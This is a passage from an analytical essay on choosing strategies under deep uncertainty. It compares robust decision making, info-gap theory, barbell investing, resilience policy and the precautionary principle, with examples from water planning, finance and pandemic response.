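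The model also assumes that the decision maker's list of situations and actions matches the real one. Lee and colleagues admit that this may seem unrealistic. They suggest adding any missing situation to the list with a probability of zero, but somebody has to notice it first. The theorems therefore cover misjudgments about the items on a complete list, but not the unknown unknowns of the fourth premise.

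Jin and Lee call a system antifragile if its average gap falls as its developers update their picture of the world, and fragile if the average rises. Unlike Taleb and Douady's definition, theirs accounts for learning over time, but a system can meet it without ever facing a shock. If the gap is 10 in the first year, 8 in the second and 6 in the third, the running average falls from 10 to 9 to 8, and the system counts as antifragile. If a new kind of attack then makes the gap 100, the average jumps to 31, though nothing in the first three years indicated that this would happen.

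Measuring the gap also requires knowing the best plan for the real world. Because this is difficult, Jin and Lee let developers compare the system with the best model they can build instead. A danger missing from both the system's picture and that model would not show up in the measurement.

Their practical advice does not depend on the theorems. They want developers to keep testing after release, invite outsiders to attack their systems, release updates to a few users first and share what they learn from failures. They treat the claim that a system has passed *the* robustness test as a warning sign. They compare small, deliberate failures to vaccination and recommend causing them in simulations or isolated test environments, where they can do little damage. This should make a system more robust to the attacks testers try, and perhaps to similar ones.

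## Choosing a strategy without probabilities

A software developer can try to break a test copy of a system and repair whatever fails. A water agency can't create a drought to test its plans, so its planners have to look for weaknesses by simulating droughts in a model of the valley. They can do this without agreeing on how likely each drought is. Other methods for choosing a strategy also assume that nobody has reliable probabilities.

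### Finding where a plan fails

Planners usually forecast the future and then look for the plan that best suits the forecast. If they disagree about the forecast, they may never get as far as the plan, and if they agree on a wrong one, they may choose a plan that fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe an alternative called robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed. The procedure has four steps:

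1. The people with a stake in the decision agree on goals, options and uncertain factors.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with a different combination of assumptions about the uncertain factors.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the runs in which the plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. Planners revise the plan to cope with those conditions, weigh what the revision would cost, and test it again.

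In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California, planned to use 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water. Its plan did not consider climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 futures that differed in climate, in the price of imported water and in how far the agency met its own targets. The agency counted the plan as failing if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

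The failures occurred when three conditions came together: rain and snow declined by at least 10 percent, the share that soaked into the aquifers declined by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The analysts kept the plan's first steps but added a rule that the agency would compare supply with demand every five years and take further action if the gap had grown too large. This cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water, which reduced the failures to 25. Adopting every improvement at once would have removed nearly all the failures but would have been the hardest to carry out.

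The analysts chose the 200 futures, so the plan's failure in 120 of them does not mean it had a 60 percent chance of failing. If they had included more dry futures, the plan would have failed more often. The five-yearly check also works only if the danger develops slowly. It suits a drought, which takes years to empty an aquifer, but it would not have helped Silicon Valley Bank, which lost a quarter of its deposits in a day.

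Analysts can also use the method to find out what someone would have to believe to prefer one option to another. After September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, so Congress guaranteed to compensate them for losses from very large attacks. When the guarantee came up for renewal in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that, without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money on almost any other assumption about what Congress would pay. Members of Congress could therefore see that the official estimate depended on an implausible guess, without having to predict their successors' behaviour.

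The largest current application is on the Colorado River. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) says that earlier probabilistic projections understated the danger and contributed to weak protection against the drought. The Bureau tested each set of operating rules in its 400 futures. If Lake Powell falls much below 3,500 feet above sea level, Glen Canyon Dam can no longer generate electricity and may not be able to release water reliably. The table shows how often each set of rules prevents this between 2027 and 2039, and how low the river's ten-year average flow would have to be before the lake would probably fall below that level at least once.

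| Operating rules | Largest planned cut in deliveries (million acre-feet a year) | Futures in which the lake stays above 3,500 feet | Ten-year average flow at which it probably would not (million acre-feet a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.6 | 4% | 19.6 |
| Basic coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 11.9 |
| Supply driven | 2.1 | 35% | 12.5 |
| Preferred, as modelled | 3.6 | 58% | 10.1 |
| Enhanced coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 9.3 |
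| Maximum flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 8.1 |

The last column is the most useful because people can compare it with the river's history. The driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year, and the Bureau expects the ten years to 2026 to average about 11.5. Under the basic and supply-driven rules, the lake would therefore probably fall too low in conditions the river has already had. The preferred rules should work until flows are about 15 percent below that record.

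A water manager can disagree with the Bureau about how likely such flows are and still use the table. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* (2026) reports that some managers and scientists thought the cuts in the January draft too small and its flow estimates too optimistic. According to Maven's Notebook's *A new lens on the Colorado River* (2025), the Bureau's collection of futures was meant to find conditions that lead to bad results, not to account for every possible outcome.

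### Extreme runs and doubtful models

Running a model a thousand times will not reveal a fault that every run shares. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, proposes a way to separate bad luck within a model from doubt about the model itself. He argues that analysts often draw a single band around a forecast, so readers can't tell whether its edges come from a one-off shock, harsher conditions or ignorance of how the world works.

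Ross builds on a technique called cross-impact balance. Experts list the factors that shape, say, a country's energy use, and score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another. A computer then works out how the factors move together from one period to the next. Ross's example has 15 factors with three possible states each, and the scores come from panels of experts simulated by AI. He ran four kinds of test, 500 times each:

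- a strong shock in a single period, 2030
- a different table of scores for each of three possible worlds, with random shocks scaled to match
- scores drawn at random around the experts' estimates, with the spread widening over time
- random shocks alone, as a baseline.

When the scores themselves were uncertain, 14 of 500 runs (2.8 percent) ended in high emissions. In the other tests, none or almost none did. An analyst who trusted the table of scores and tested it only against severe shocks would have concluded that high emissions were practically impossible.

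Ross warns against reading 2.8 percent as the probability of high emissions, since the shares depend on settings he chose for illustration. The runs with uncertain scores also included random shocks, so he does not attribute the whole difference to the scores. The method also does not account for factors missing from the list. He leaves that to future work, suggesting, for instance, adding candidate factors in some runs and omitting them in others.

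### How wrong the best guess can be

Yakov Ben-Haim, an Israeli engineer, developed *info-gap theory* for planners who have a best guess but do not know how wrong it may be. Let *x₀* be the best guess of the shock, and let *U*(α, *x₀*) be the set of all shocks that differ from it by at most α. When α is zero the set contains only the guess, and it grows as α grows. As before, *L(s, x)* is the loss and *c* the largest acceptable loss. The robustness of strategy *s* is then

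α̂(*s*) = max {α ≥ 0 : *L(s, x)* ≤ *c* for every *x* in *U*(α, *x₀*)}.

Suppose a charity has 60,000 dollars in reserve and loses 20,000 dollars in each month that donations are down. Its trustees guess that a slump would last two months. The reserve would last three, so the charity could survive a slump one month longer than the trustees guessed. If it moved to a cheaper office and lost only 12,000 dollars a month, the reserve would last five months, and the charity could survive a slump three months longer than they guessed.

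The formula also shows that the trustees can tolerate less error in their guess if they demand a smaller loss. If they insist on losing no more than 40,000 dollars in the present office, which is exactly the loss their guess implies, they can tolerate no error at all. Ben-Haim therefore advises planners to work out how much error they can tolerate under a range of demands before they settle on one.

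Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has campaigned against info-gap theory for years. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, he argues that its formula is a simple case of Wald's worst-case rule and equivalent to an older measure called the radius of stability. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), he describes this as the radius of the largest circle around the guess that contains no failure. His main objection is that the measure is local, since nothing outside the circle affects the result. He therefore calls the theory "thoroughly unsuitable" for severe uncertainty, in which the guess may be far from the truth.

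Suppose engineers are choosing a mount to protect a delicate instrument from vibration. They guess that the vibration will be 20 cycles a second, but it could be anything from 5 to 45. Mount A works between 15 and 25 and fails everywhere else. Mount B works at every frequency except those between 22 and 24, where it resonates. The formula gives A a robustness of 5 and B only 2, so the engineers would choose A, even though A works over a quarter of the possible range and B over 95 percent of it.

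Ben-Haim replies that Wald's rule requires planners to know how bad the worst case could be, while info-gap requires them to know only how bad a result they can accept. He adds that α has no upper limit, so the search is not confined to a neighbourhood of the guess. This is true when a strategy tolerates large errors, but it does not help mount B, because the search stops at the smallest error that makes B fail, however well B performs under larger ones.

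Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, but a special case of an old rule can still be a good rule. If the engineers measured the vibration at the site and got 20, the true frequency is probably close to that, and A is the better choice. If 20 is little more than a starting point, B is better. Someone has to judge how good the guess is before using the formula, and the formula doesn't help with that judgment.

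### Spare capacity and the barbell

Robust decision making and info-gap theory both require a model that connects shocks to losses. Taleb's advice for the fourth quadrant, where losses are open-ended and tails are fat, is for people who trust no such model. He tells them to avoid optimization and "learn to love redundancy", meaning spare capacity that has no use on an ordinary day. He compares this capacity to an option, because the owner pays for it and hopes never to need it. Goldman Sachs handled 24 times its average daily volume of transactions on one day in August 2007, and Taleb wonders whether 29 times would have blown up the system.

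Spare capacity protects against any shock that uses up capacity, whatever its cause. A household with six months' wages in savings can pay for a broken boiler or get through a job loss without having foreseen either. Spare capacity helps against unknown unknowns, but only if it is of the right kind, since savings do not replace a lost kidney, and only if the same event does not destroy both the spare and the original. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators together. One generator at reactor 6 kept working because it was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground, and engineers used it to cool reactors 5 and 6.

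In *The Black Swan*, Taleb recommends a *barbell* strategy for investing, with money at both extremes of risk and nothing in the middle. The investor puts 85 to 90 percent into extremely safe assets, such as short-term government debt, and the rest into highly speculative bets. The usual alternative is to put everything into medium-risk assets, but then the investor depends on someone having measured that risk correctly. With the barbell, the loss on the speculative end is capped, as it was for the investor who kept 80 percent in cash.

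The cap protects the whole portfolio only if the safe end keeps its buying power. American consumer prices rose by about 14 percent over 2021 and 2022, while short-term government debt earned about 2 percent. An investor with 90 percent of a portfolio in such debt lost about a tenth of that money's buying power, almost as much as if the whole speculative end had become worthless.

The speculative end may also be a poor investment. In 2012 the investment researcher Antti Ilmanen reviewed decades of market data and concluded that buyers of crash insurance and lottery-like assets had done badly on average. Taleb objected that one large event missing from the data could reverse the result. He may be right, but the same objection could be made to any record of losses on speculative bets. Ilmanen's evidence is some reason to keep the speculative end small, as the barbell already does.

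### Stabilizers, buffers and backstops

A household can look after its own savings, but a bank's safety depends on other banks. Barth and Schreft therefore address governments. They want the financial system to stay away from what they call the cliff, the breaking point beyond which it is too damaged to function, whichever shock pushes it there. Their *resilience principle* is that policies should be:

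- adaptable, adjusting to new conditions more or less automatically
- universal, covering nearly all firms and markets, so that risky business cannot simply move to where the rules do not apply
- systemic, protecting the vital functions of the whole system and not each firm in it.

*Automatic stabilizers*, one of three proposed kinds of policy, act by a rule fixed in advance. Unemployment insurance, for example, pays out more in a recession without anyone diagnosing the cause. On American stock exchanges, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 percent.

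*Buffers* are reserves that firms must build up in good times. Barth and Schreft suggest that every company with limited liability set aside 1 percent of its profits, with the share rising by a percentage point after each profitable year up to some maximum. In a crisis, companies would have to use up these reserves before they could receive government help.

*Backstops* are last resorts that only a government can provide, such as emergency loans from the central bank. Some have to exist before the crisis, because nobody can quickly build a spare payment system or a seed bank like the one on Svalbard, which stores copies of the world's crop seeds.

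The proposal's main strength is that none of these policies relies on officials being better than bankers at foreseeing trouble, but automatic rules can misfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a fall of 5 percent and ended it for the day after a fall of 7 percent. The rule ended trading early twice in its first four days. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before the halt, and the regulator dropped the rule. The American rule came into effect four times in March 2020 without a similar rush. The difference may be due to the thresholds, which people have to choose.

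Protection can also encourage risk-taking. The economists Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole showed in a 2012 model that if the government helps only when many banks are in trouble at once, each bank is safer taking the same risks as the others than different ones. Barth and Schreft call it farfetched that firms would deliberately take the risks that lead to a crisis in the hope of a bailout, but in this model banks can take such risks without wanting a crisis.

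Barth and Schreft also write that if the system still functions after a crisis, this proves that the policies kept it from the cliff. But a system that was never close to the cliff would still function too, so officials who accepted this proof could justify a buffer of any size.

### Ruin and precaution

In 2014, Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and three co-authors proposed a version of the *precautionary principle* for losses from which nobody could recover. Under this principle, nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe global harm to health or the environment without near-certainty that it is safe, and those who want to take it must provide the evidence. Taleb had already defended the same reasoning with everyday examples. People lock their doors without evidence that a thief is about, and refuse a drink that might be poisoned without evidence that it is.

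The argument for treating ruin differently from ordinary losses is that small risks of ruin accumulate when they are repeated. Suppose a venture has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a society and otherwise brings large gains. People who weigh its costs against its benefits once might accept it. If they accept 1,000 such ventures, the chance that one of them brings ruin is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent, and ruin would make the gains from the others worthless. Ordinary losses are different because a company that loses money on one venture can make it back on the next.

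The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same. If people learn from each venture and halve the risk every time, the total chance of ruin stays below 2 in 1,000 however many ventures they undertake. So a society that keeps taking risks can avoid destroying itself, but only if it reduces those risks quickly.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, since every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk of serious harm. Taleb and his co-authors answer that their version applies only to harm that is both irreversible and able to spread everywhere. Crossing the road is exempt because an accident would kill one person but would not threaten humanity. They also exempt nuclear power, because they regard the harm from an accident as local. They do not exempt genetically modified crops,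 because genes can spread through ecosystems.

This restriction meets much of Sunstein's objection but fails in the cases where guidance matters most. Some scientists have suggested cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Spraying could disrupt rainfall in many countries, while not spraying could let the ice sheets pass a point beyond which they keep melting for centuries. There are grounds to suspect irreversible global harm from either choice, and nobody can be nearly certain that either is safe. The principle then forbids spraying, but only because it treats spraying as an action and letting the planet warm as inaction.

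The term "suspect" also needs a limit. The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, it also forbids the precaution, since someone can always imagine the precaution ending in catastrophe. People therefore need at least a rough judgment of which suspicions are serious.

The principle works best when the precaution is easy to undo. On January 26, 2020, when only a few thousand cases of COVID-19 had been confirmed worldwide, Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Taleb urged governments to restrict travel. They argued that acting early would cause some losses but that failing to act could lead to ruin. Governments could have lifted the restrictions within weeks if the virus had turned out to be mild, but they could not have reversed its spread. The advice was good and did not depend on a forecast of the death toll. But a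 government that followed it for every new infection would also have closed its borders for outbreaks that died out on their own, and would have borne the losses from each closure.

### Paying for protection

Protection looks wasteful until it is needed. From 2017 CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, paid for a hedge against market crashes, partly through Universa, the firm that Taleb advises. The hedge lost a little money in most months. The fund's managers decided to end it and had closed Universa's part by January 2020. Between February 19 and March 23, American shares fell by a third. Press reports estimated that CalPERS had missed a payoff of more than $1 billion.

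Universa told investors that its hedge had returned more than 3,600 percent in March, but that was the return on the small sum at stake. CalPERS had nearly 400 billion dollars, so 1 billion was about a quarter of 1 percent of the fund. Its managers said that the hedge was expensive, that they could not make it large enough to matter, and that government bonds and steadier shares protected the fund more cheaply. They stopped at an unlucky moment, but the crash does not show that their reasons were bad, because the same decision would have looked prudent if the crash had come ten years later.

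Suppose a hedge costs 0.5 percent of a fund every year and pays 15 percent in a crash. It breaks even if a crash comes once in 30 years, so the fund gains if crashes come every 20 years and loses if they come every 60. Thirty years of records can't establish which rate is right. A fund might still buy the hedge if a crash would otherwise leave it unable to pay pensions, just as people insure their houses although insurers on average collect more than they pay out.

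The way a risk is described affects people's willingness to take it. Taleb reports that in experiments he ran with the psychologist Daniel Goldstein, people readily took risks that would hit them "once every thirty years" but not the same risks when told that the chance was 3 percent a year.

Economists can calculate the right amount of protection when they have probabilities. In 1956 the Dutch mathematician David van Dantzig worked out how high a dike should be by comparing the cost of raising it with the flood losses that the extra height would prevent on average. Without a flood probability, this calculation is impossible. The California water agency knew that its revised plan failed in 25 futures instead of 120, but it could not calculate whether 25 was few enough. The charity's trustees know that the cheaper office would let them survive a slump that lasts three months longer than they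 expect, but not whether that is long enough. Barth and Schreft do not specify the maximum percentage of profits that companies should set aside.

Planners can, however, work out what their spending implies. If an extra metre of dike costs 10 million dollars and the flood it guards against would cause a billion dollars of damage, it pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of that flood over the dike's lifetime by more than 1 percentage point. A council that builds it has in effect judged that it does, or that the flood would be worse than its cost in money. Critics are partly right that these methods still rely on unstated probabilities, but the council does not need an exact figure. Engineers who disagree about whether the chance falls by 3 points or by 20 can still agree to build.

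### "Robust to anything"

People cannot choose between strategies by requiring robustness to every possible shock, though they sometimes say they want such robustness. Every available strategy for running a city or a bank fails this test, because some shock would cause an unacceptable loss. Raising the acceptable loss does not help, since any strategy passes if the limit is high enough.

Without probabilities, we can still prefer one strategy to another if it survives more shocks at no extra cost. Such cases are rare, because protection against many shocks usually covers less of the loss from each. Ten thousand dollars in savings helps with a flood, an illness or a lost job, but does not rebuild a house. For the same sum over the years, a household might buy flood insurance that pays 200,000 dollars after a flood and nothing after anything else. A household by a river that floods often should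 probably buy the insurance first, and one on a hill should keep the savings. Each needs at least a rough idea of its flood risk to choose.

*Resilient Radio Access Networks* suggests basing a system's design on as few assumptions as possible, keeping those assumptions general, and making sure the system still works when they fail. For example, a phone mast with its own battery works for some hours after a power cut, whatever the cause. Designers can apply this advice without listing possible causes of failure, but only to the assumptions they have noticed.

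One weak assumption can be worse than ten strong ones, so counting a strategy's assumptions is not enough to judge its robustness. A company that keeps all its cash in one bank is ready for almost any emergency as long as the bank can pay. When regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday in March 2023, companies with all their cash there did not know that weekend whether they could pay their staff.
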